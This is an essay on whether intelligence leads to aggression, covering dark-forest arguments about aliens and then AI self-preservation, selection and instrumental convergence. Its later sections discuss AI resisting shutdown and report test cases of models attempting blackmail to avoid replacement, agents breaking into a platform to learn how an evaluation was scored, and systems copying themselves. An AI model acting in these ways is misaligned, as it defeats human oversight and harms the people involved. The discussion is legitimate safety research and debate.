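Hawking did not explain why intelligence should lead to conquest, but Live Science's *Is Stephen Hawking Right About Hostile Aliens?* offers a reason from human evolution. Mark Flinn, an anthropologist at the University of Missouri, thinks that predators and food shortages gradually became less of a problem for our ancestors, until their success depended mainly on how they dealt with one another. Intelligence would then have risen much as in Humphrey's ratchet. The biologist David Carrier adds that humans can make a fist, which chimpanzees cannot, and that men's facial bones are sturdier than women's,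 perhaps as protection against punches. If competition made our ancestors both clever and violent, it might do the same to species on other planets.

This is at most one route to intelligence, and octopuses seem to have taken another. Carrier's evidence is about how our ancestors fought, and does not show that the best fighters were the cleverest. He himself says that fights to the death evolve only where an animal must mate or die, a condition that applies to some fig wasps and has little to do with intelligence.

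The kind of competition Flinn describes also favors animals that can win allies. He considers lasting alliances between groups uniquely human, so he is unsure that aliens could negotiate with us. However, researchers have since found that the bonobos of Kokolopori cooperate across groups. The article also raises the opposite possibility, that only a cooperative species could get into space.

### The dark forest

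The Chinese novelist Liu Cixin gave the fear of aliens a more systematic form in *The Dark Forest* (2008), which compares the universe to a forest at night, full of hidden hunters who shoot anyone they find. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Survival is a civilisation's first need.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the universe's resources are finite.
3. No civilisation can be sure of another's intentions, or convince the other of its own.
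4. Technology can advance so suddenly that a weak civilisation may soon become a dangerous one.
5. A civilisation that knows where another is can destroy it at little risk to itself.
6. The safest policy is therefore to stay hidden and destroy any civilisation one finds.

Some writers use the name only for hiding. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025), for example, distinguishes this idea from the "Berserker hypothesis", in which a civilisation sends out probes to destroy potential enemies.

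People usually defend premise 1 and the first half of premise 2 with biology. The finite supply of resources is a matter of physics. Premises 3 to 5 concern strategy and technology, and their truth doesn't depend on whether a species' ancestors fought.

Premise 1 resembles claim C, but it concerns the survival of a civilisation, and natural selection gives no general reason to expect a civilisation's members to put that first. Dornhaus notes in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”* that some species may even have evolved themselves into extinction. A better defence of premise 1 is that civilisations careless about their survival tend to disappear, so any we meet will probably have taken some care. A civilisation might also protect itself as a means to other goals. But it could last a long time through luck or isolation, and even one that takes care to survive need not put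 survival before everything else.

Continual growth is doubtful too. People in most rich countries have fewer than two children on average, although they could feed more. Even if growth would eventually exhaust the universe's resources, neighbours with plenty of uninhabited planets and asteroids between them have no immediate reason to fight.

### Attack without an aggressive drive

The strategic premises can lead to war between two civilisations that would both prefer peace. Suppose that each must decide whether to attack before it knows what the other will do. The numbers below are invented, and show how good each outcome is for the civilisation making the choice:

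| | The other holds back | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Attack | 8 | 4 |

Both do best if neither attacks. Unlike in the Hawk-Dove game, an attacker wins no prize, and even a successful attack leaves it slightly worse off than peace would. But if the other attacks with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average and attacking is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, so attacking is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/3.

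Fear can raise *p* above that point. Suppose a peaceful civilisation thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its neighbour is hostile by nature, which alone would not justify an attack. But a peaceful neighbour might also attack out of fear. If the chance of that is 20 per cent too, the total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 36 per cent, and the first civilisation should now attack, even if its neighbour is in fact peaceful.

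Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, call this a Hobbesian trap. They argue that reassurance would fail because we learn what words mean by seeing how others use them in a shared setting. Two civilisations that only exchange signals have no such setting, so neither could be sure what the other's promises meant.

The trap is one way intelligence might lead to violence, and the evidence from animals does not test it. A hyena that hears strangers calling responds to an existing threat. Only a species with much greater foresight can fear what a distant neighbour could do in a thousand years, or worry about what that neighbour fears. But the trap depends on attack being fairly safe. If retaliation reduced the value of a lone attack from 8 to 5, attacking would be better only if *p* were above 56 per cent.

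### Retaliation and witnesses

Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, argues that attack is much less safe than premise 5 suggests. He accepts that even harmless explorers could look dangerous, since a one-tonne probe travelling at half the speed of light would carry about half as much energy as all the world's nuclear weapons. But to escape punishment, an attacker has to identify all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victims' ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking any third civilisation. If it is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all four succeed is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent, which leaves an 18.5 per cent risk of being attacked in return. At 90 per cent confidence, the risk is 34 per cent.

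Distance makes such confidence hard to reach. Korhonen estimates that even if the galaxy contained a million evenly spread civilisations, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart, so an attacker's information would be at least 400 years out of date by the time its weapons arrived. Survivors are another danger. Korhonen calculates that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1 per cent a year could reach seven billion in little more than 700 years. The correct figure is about 1,400, but that is still a short time for a civilisation that wanted permanent safety.

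The calculation assumes that the four conditions are independent and that every imperfect attack brings retaliation, so it may exaggerate the risk. More importantly, a frightened civilisation would compare that risk with the danger of doing nothing. An 18.5 per cent chance of retaliation would not deter it if it thought its neighbour had a 40 per cent chance of attacking first. Korhonen also sets aside attacks from hatred or ideology, and assumes that a civilisation too advanced to fear retaliation would have little reason to attack. That leaves out Hawking's most worrying case, in which the aliens value us no more than we value bacteria.

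Korhonen's main evidence is the Cold War. In 1954 a military study group briefed President Eisenhower on a plan to provoke war with the Soviet Union before it became too strong. The plan followed the same reasoning as the dark forest, but the United States did not attack. This is encouraging, though the two sides belonged to one species, lived on one planet and could exchange messages within minutes.

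Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that finding one civilisation nearby would suggest that there were many others we had not seen, and that something might be stopping them from attacking us. If both sides reasoned this way, each would expect less danger from the other and the trap would disappear. But Jebari and Asker leave open what is stopping the attacks, and the other civilisations might have left us alone only because they had not noticed us.

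In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of the decision and found that ten assumed everyone knew who the players were. In Dam's model, a civilisation that wants to survive as long as possible has found a neighbour and must attack it, cooperate with it or do neither. Others that it has not detected may attack it, help it or strike the neighbour. If the neighbour is certain to keep attacking and nobody else is involved, a civilisation that strikes back can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of the next three time steps, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. When undetected parties may be involved, striking back is the better choice whatever the civilisation believes about them, provided the chance that one of them will act is no more than about 45 per cent. Above that, another course is better under some beliefs, for example because a witness might punish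 whoever strikes.

Over two hundred further steps, the threshold falls to about 4 per cent if the model allows for helpers that could make survival almost certain. This undermines the idea that striking first is the safest policy whoever else may be out there. Dam assumes premise 1, so even a civilisation that cares only about its own survival cannot simply follow the dark forest rule. The result does not justify trust, however, because without further assumptions the threshold for cooperating is also below one half.

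### Selection between planets

In *Too Damned Quiet?*, written in 2005, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) suggested an explanation for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens when there are so many stars. Perhaps life is common and species from different planets often meet, but the meetings tend to destroy the conspicuous ones. The survivors would then be inconspicuous, including some that merely lacked the initiative to advertise themselves, so the galaxy could become silent without any species choosing to hide. Inhabited planets are far apart and hard to find, so hiding might work better in space than on Earth.

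Kent pointed out that a predator that destroys a conspicuous species may reveal its own presence. If fear of this deters every predator, conspicuous species are safe again. He therefore expected a mixture of predators, watchers and species that stay at home. Even a cautious species might destroy a conspicuous neighbour to keep it from attracting a more dangerous species.

Kent argued against the idea that advanced species would have stopped competing. Anything alive, he replied, has evolved to compete for resources and reproduce, so it has probably kept a strong urge to live and multiply. That is a reasonable guess about individuals, but such an urge can lead to trade or restraint as well as conquest. The process he describes also doesn't meet all the conditions for natural selection, because a quiet civilisation that never leaves home has no daughter civilisations to inherit its quietness.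 Predation could remove noisy civilisations, but it could not make the rest better at hiding over generations, as selection improves the camouflage of moths.

The removal would also have to be almost complete. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes this point about hiding and self-destruction, noting that much of the puzzle would remain even if 99 per cent of civilisations annihilated themselves. It concludes that we may well be alone in the galaxy, in which case the silence is not evidence of danger.

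In *Should Evolution Necessarily Be Egolution?*, Ivanko (2017) uses selection between planets to reach the opposite conclusion from Kent's. In his simulation, up to 100 coloured circles drift around a square. A circle's radius represents its energy and its colour represents its genes. When two circles meet in an altruistic population, the larger gives half its energy to the smaller, so circles of 8 and 4 units become 4 and 8. In a selfish population, the larger takes half of the smaller's energy, so the same circles become 10 and 2. Circles that grow large enough can divide, and are more likely to divide if their colour is close to a target. Whenever a population produces the target colour, Ivanko changes the target.

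Ivanko tried many combinations of the sizes at which circles were born, divided and died. In 27 of them, altruistic populations typically reached all eight targets within a million steps. Selfish populations did not do so in any combination, and most soon dwindled to almost nothing. He suggests that altruistic life might therefore last longer on its planet and have more time to become intelligent and travel through space.

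The two kinds of circle never live together, however, so the simulation leaves out the main obstacle to altruism, which is that a selfish individual can exploit generous neighbours. The selfish circles are also far more extreme than any real animal, because they rob one another at every meeting. The result shows that constant robbery can ruin a population, but not that selection would prevent it. Planets also do not reproduce, and neither do Kent's quiet civilisations.

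### Reasons to expect cooperation

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, listed many possible outcomes of contact without estimating how likely each was. Their main reason to expect cooperation is that rapid growth may be impossible to sustain across a galaxy. If so, civilisations that expand exponentially would collapse, and the survivors would have learnt to manage their resources and have little need of ours. This assumes that a species careful with its own resources will also be careful with other species' planets. Baum and colleagues recognise an exception, a "maximally expansive" civilisation that spreads as fast as it sustainably can and destroys us if we get in its way.

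They also describe aliens that might destroy us for unselfish reasons. A species that valued all civilisations equally might see how fast we were expanding and kill us to protect the others. Visitors could also harm us by accident, for example by bringing a disease. Neither danger requires a species that is aggressive or puts its own survival first.

Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, is much more confident. Borisenko argues that if a planet sends out colonies, it soon loses control of them, and they may become better than the home planet at surviving in space. The home planet can then be safe only in a cooperative network with collective defence. Borisenko expects mature civilisations to see this and avoid conflict, so hostile ones would be rare. In reply to Hawking, Borisenko says that hostility on Earth comes from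 scarcity, and that interstellar transport is too expensive for conquest to be profitable.

The argument about transport is good, at least against raids for raw materials, but it doesn't apply to attacks made out of fear. The argument for collective defence depends on civilisations being able to identify an attacker and trust one another across many light years. Borisenko credits Korhonen with showing its advantages, but Korhonen only argued that they were plausible, and thought allies would probably arrive too late to stop a surprise attack. The network is also peaceful only towards its members, since it would destroy the "pathologically hostile", and it keeps the peace by being ready to fight, like Retaliator in Maynard Smith and Price's game.

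### Which species would we meet?

Even if we knew how all technological species behaved, the ones we met might be unusual. Two reasons to expect this seem to point in opposite directions.

A species must cooperate on a large scale to build spacecraft, and it must avoid destroying itself with the weapons that the same knowledge makes possible. A civilisation with a 1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. If the annual risk is 0.01 per cent, its chance of lasting that long is 90 per cent. Old civilisations should therefore mostly be those that avoided ruinous wars among themselves. However, they might have done so through a single brutal government, and a species at peace with itself can still be hostile to outsiders. Rivalry can also speed up technology, as it did when ballistic missiles were adapted into the first rockets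 to put people into orbit.

On the other hand, species that expand are easier to meet. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 civilisations stay in their own planetary systems and the other ten each settle 1,000 systems. The ten would occupy 91 per cent of all inhabited systems, so a traveller who reached a random inhabited system would probably find expansionists there, even though only 1 per cent of civilisations were expansionist. The bias would be stronger still if aliens came to us, because those that stayed at home could not come. A search for radio signals is instead biased towards species that broadcast, on purpose or by accident.

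A species could expand without conquest by settling only empty planets. But the two effects are compatible, so a species could be peaceful at home and ruthless abroad. To calculate which effect is stronger, we would need to know how often civilisations destroy themselves and how many of the survivors expand. Baum and colleagues note that if exponential expansion across the galaxy were possible, we would probably have seen it by now, so the most aggressive expansionists may be rare or absent.

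### One planet and one technological species

Dornhaus, a biologist at the University of Arizona, argues that animals on Earth are a fairly good guide to some features of alien life. Learning, navigation and tool use have evolved many times here because they are often worth the time and energy they take, so they should be common wherever complex life exists. But intelligence helps an organism reach its goals and does not determine them. Some microbes and insects are highly altruistic, and some fairly intelligent animals are solitary, so she sees no reason to expect an intelligent alien to be either cooperative or unsociable.

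She does expect all evolved species to care about reproducing and about gathering and defending resources. This gives some support to the biological premises of the dark forest, though "care about" is too strong. Selection favours desires that led to reproduction in the past, and a species that changes its surroundings as much as we have may satisfy those desires without having more young.

Human-like intelligence is much harder to generalise about, because it has evolved only once that we know of. Dornhaus notes that it evolved in 100 per cent of trials if Earth counts as one trial, but in about one in ten million if every living species counts as a trial. We can't tell from our own existence which figure is right, because we could only ask the question on a planet where such intelligence had evolved. Biologists also don't know why it evolved. Dornhaus favours sexual selection, though this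 is still only a hypothesis. On this view, the human brain grew because it impressed mates, like a peacock's tail, so human-like intelligence might not be the result of violent competition.

The same problem affects any attempt to infer alien behaviour from ours. One example is some evidence, but it is far from conclusive. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that all technological species wage war and that only half of them do. The fact that humans wage war should raise the probability that all do from 50 to 67 per cent. A second warlike species would raise it to 80 per cent, and a single peaceful one would reduce it to zero.

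Apes, crows and octopuses provide more examples of intelligence, and the octopus line evolved it separately from ours. But none of them has developed advanced technology, and all of them descend from the same early life on Earth. Evolutionary theory applies more widely than these examples because it holds wherever living things reproduce and pass on their traits. It predicts that an animal's readiness to fight will depend on what it can gain and what it risks, but nobody knows what the ancestors of an alien species stood to gain or lose by fighting.

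Some models make no assumption about whether extraterrestrial civilisations are aggressive. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* allows them to be either communicative or belligerent, and calculates how often we should send messages. The recommended frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the risk, so if the risk is ten times higher, we should transmit about a tenth as often. Using the formula still requires an estimate of how dangerous the listeners are.

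## Applying the argument to machines, which did not evolve as animals did

Researchers can test AI systems, unlike extraterrestrials, but these systems did not evolve as animals did. People have nonetheless long predicted that machines would come to rule us. The novelist Samuel Butler did so in 1863, four years after Darwin published the *Origin*. In this debate, "dominance" usually means a wish to take control rather than social rank. A machine's attack on people, like an extraterrestrial's, would not be aggression within a species, so the dispute is more about the idea behind claims A and B, that intelligence creates a wish to dominate, than about the claims themselves.

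### Intelligence without an evolved drive

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our ancestors. Among violent primates, intelligence helped individuals win rank and mates. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, they wrote, and "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Natural selection gave animals an instinct to survive, but AI systems never went through it, so Zador and LeCun expect artificial intelligence to serve whatever goals people set.

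In an essay for Human Progress, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes a similar point from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker writes that no law of nature turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and jokes that women are a highly intelligent form of life that evolved without that defect. The example is a better argument against the idea that intelligence brings a drive to dominate than against the idea that it brings self-preservation. Boudry adds in a footnote that women also want to stay alive and do not let other people rewrite their goals, and an AI might likewise resist shutdown even if it had no wish to conquer anybody.

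The animal evidence supports Zador and LeCun's central claim that intelligence does not determine how violent a species is. Bonobos and eastern chimpanzees are about equally intelligent but kill at very different rates. Octopus mothers support the claim that selection supplies the drive to survive, since they lose that drive after breeding even though octopuses can solve problems such as opening jars. Other details of the argument are weaker. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence, yet female meerkats kill one another's pups, and female bonobos in zoos are about as aggressive as males. They also write that intelligence evolved because it helped the species to survive and spread, but biologists abandoned this good-of-the-species reasoning in the 1960s.

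Studies of animals show that intelligence can accompany many different motives, but because all animals have evolved drives, they can't show what an intelligent system with no evolved motives would do.

### Competition among AI systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI is subject to natural selection. The three conditions for selection do not require genes, and he thinks AI meets them: systems differ from one another, developers base new ones on old ones, and they copy successful designs. Web browsers evolved in much this way. Chrome became so popular that Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer and built a new browser on the same technology.

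Hendrycks expects competition to favour AI traits that nobody set out to create. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival only tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it. Or suppose a business can easily switch off one AI system but can't remove another without serious disruption. It will probably keep the second system for longer. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they spread a system's information at the expense of others, but he says they require no selfish intention.

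Even a small copying advantage could let loosely constrained systems displace strict ones. If developers copied them 5 per cent more often in every generation, their share would grow from 1 to 99 per cent in about 188 generations, which is nearly 16 years at one generation a month or about six months at one a day. Fairly weak selection against them would prevent this. If developers found and scrapped one in 21 of the loosely constrained systems in each generation, the advantage would disappear, and if they scrapped more, the strict systems would displace the loose ones. The outcome therefore depends on whether developers can recognise the trait and want to remove it.

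Hendrycks is less convincing when he moves from spreading to self-preservation. He writes that an AI that does not preserve itself will, by definition, be less likely to propagate. This overlooks cases such as the stinging honeybee, and Claim C often rests on the same mistake. Developers copy a design rather than a particular running program. A design might spread to millions of computers partly because every copy stops when its user tells it to. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler making a similar point, that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems struggling to survive. Hendrycks's hard-to-remove system shows that selection could favour self-preservation in some circumstances, but not that it generally will.

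### Domestication and going feral

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Owners usually destroy a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it from breeding, so selection has made most dogs gentle, as it did Belyaev's foxes. Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, AI has been domesticated so far, because developers decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. They argue that Hendrycks starts from a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only without a breeder.

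"The Selfish Machine?" uses a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher who also studied the throwing octopuses, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It classes AI as a marginal case. Companies borrow from their rivals as well as from their own earlier products, so lines of descent mix, and engineers can make large planned changes instead of waiting for small random ones. Most importantly, the people doing the selecting can think ahead.

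Domestication does not guarantee safety, however. Breeders have produced vicious dogs on purpose, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Competition might also produce something that no developer wants. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. Hendrycks sees the opposite trend in AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but developers have since moved to systems that perform better and are much harder to understand.

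Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is more opaque than an aircraft and has far more uses, so regulators will struggle to foresee every way it can fail. They reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a breeder's misjudgment of a puppy results in one dangerous dog, while a developer may release millions of copies of a misjudged model.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the danger would return if AI "went feral", meaning that AI systems copied themselves without human control and the copies varied and competed for computing power or money over many generations. This could happen by accident, or somebody could set up such a contest deliberately, for example to breed better weapons. Boudry and Friederich doubt that very intelligent systems would leave their own evolution to blind selection, because they could plan it.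 Such planning might prevent machines from developing animal instincts, but they could still plan for goals that are bad for us.

The dispute resumed in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, in which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguished "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. According to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), they think evolving AI could be dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Viruses are a precedent, since they evolve to exploit us without any intelligence. If this is right, the danger comes from uncontrolled copying rather than intelligence, so the argument doesn't support claim B.

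Boudry answered that such evolution was not close. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, objected that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but ten million uses a day would produce about ten failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit instructions. Boudry replied that breeders also had to judge dogs only by behaviour and appearance, but he supports the proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI. The two sides therefore differ mainly over how close the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders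 and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

### Survival as a means to other goals

A machine might also protect itself for a reason that has nothing to do with selection. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless their designers counteracted them. He later condensed the case for self-protection into a single sentence about a chess-playing robot, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

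1. The robot has a goal, such as winning chess games, and chooses the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
2. It can foresee that it will win no more games once somebody switches it off.
3. Other things being equal, it therefore expects to win more games if it stays on.
4. So it has a reason to prevent shutdown, unless its goals or design give it a stronger reason not to.

The same four steps apply if the robot's goal is to make paperclips or forecast the weather, and they don't depend on where that goal came from. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea as the "instrumental convergence thesis", which LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises as the view that a few goals are useful as means to almost all others. These include staying in operation and acquiring resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, but they need not involve anything like fear or hunger.

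The argument therefore applies to evolved species too. Someone who wants to finish writing a novel has a reason to look both ways before crossing the road, even without any fear of death, and an extraterrestrial with long-term plans would have a similar reason. This gives claim C some support independent of natural selection. It also connects self-preservation with intelligence, because an agent must foresee its own end to reach step 2. Most animals probably flee from danger without this reasoning.

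But the argument treats survival as a means to a goal, and other considerations can outweigh a means. Imagine a robot whose only goal is to save as many lives as possible. It expects to save three people if it stays in service, but it could save five now by entering a collapsing building that will crush it. Going in serves its goal better. The exact goal also matters. If a newer machine would win more games, the chess robot has a reason to accept replacement if its goal is that somebody wins as many games as possible, but not if its goal is to win them itself. Even in the second case, it values survival only as a means of winning.

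A reason to survive is also not always a reason to fight. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI unsure it could defeat humanity would have less reason to fight and more reason to cooperate. Suppose an AI could get 60 per cent of what it wants by cooperating, all of it by winning a conflict, and nothing by losing. It should fight only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. This is reassuring about moderately powerful systems but not about very powerful ones. As in the dark forest argument, a conflict could arise from calculation without any aggressive temperament.

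### The argument over the coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public exchange about Zador and LeCun's article. In it, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person may switch the robot off on the way, but the robot can disable the person first. If the chance of shutdown is *q*, the robot succeeds with probability 1 − *q* if it leaves the person alone, and with certainty if it disables the person. Disabling the person is better for any *q* above zero, however small, because the robot's reward includes no penalty for harming people. Russell argued that the robot needs no survival instinct, hatred or desire for power to behave this way.

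Zador replied that attacking people would be dangerous for a robot, since they might retaliate. If striking first fails with probability *r*, the robot should do it only when the probability of shutdown, *q*, is greater than *r*. With a 1 per cent risk of shutdown and a 5 per cent risk of retaliation, it should leave the person alone. Russell answered that Zador had changed the problem. Russell's example shows that an agent can have a reason to resist shutdown without an evolved drive, but not how often real systems will have a reason strong enough to act on. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, complained that nobody in the exchange saw that they should have been debating how likely seeking power was to be the best strategy.

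LeCun also objected that the robot's reason to protect itself ends once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would leave out safeguards, just as only a foolish carmaker would leave out brakes. Boudry develops this idea in his Human Progress essay. Designers could give AI systems goals that apply only while the system is running and are always subject to new instructions, and could cancel the whole reward if the system resists shutdown. Cancelling the reward would work in Russell's example, since the robot would then gain nothing by striking first.

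Whether it would work outside the example depends on how well people can specify and instil what they want. Russell pointed out that designers often get this wrong. He took LeCun's own remark that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks as proof that the company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. A more recent case also counts against relying on designers' good sense. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. An ordinary goal with no obvious connection to survival therefore seems to have led to harmful behaviour.

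The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, thought the disagreement was partly about how much risk to accept. He suggested that Zador and LeCun seemed satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell was not, because the remaining 0.1 per cent might include human extinction.

LeCun also argued that reasons of this kind must be much weaker than built-in drives, because otherwise orangutans, which are clever but solitary, would try to dominate others. Orangutans are a poor test because an ape that feeds alone has little to gain from controlling other apes, so Omohundro's reasoning would not predict much dominance in them either. Boudry's observation that no chess program resists being unplugged just before checkmate has a similar weakness. Ordinary chess programs represent only the board, so they never reach step 2, but AI agents that carry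 out long tasks on computers can reason about what might interrupt them.

Tests published in 2025 and 2026 found that some AI models acted to avoid shutdown or replacement, at least in invented scenarios. EA Crux Project's *Instrumental Convergence* lists such results for models from several companies. In one scenario, Anthropic's model Claude played an email agent and attempted blackmail to stop a company from replacing it. Claude may have been protecting its ability to carry out its task, in line with Omohundro's reasoning. Boudry thinks it was role-playing, because models learn from human writing and the scenario practically invited them to continue the story as a desperate person would. Varying the story while keeping the task the same could help distinguish these explanations. Boudry accepts that even role-play is reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to email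 and bank accounts.
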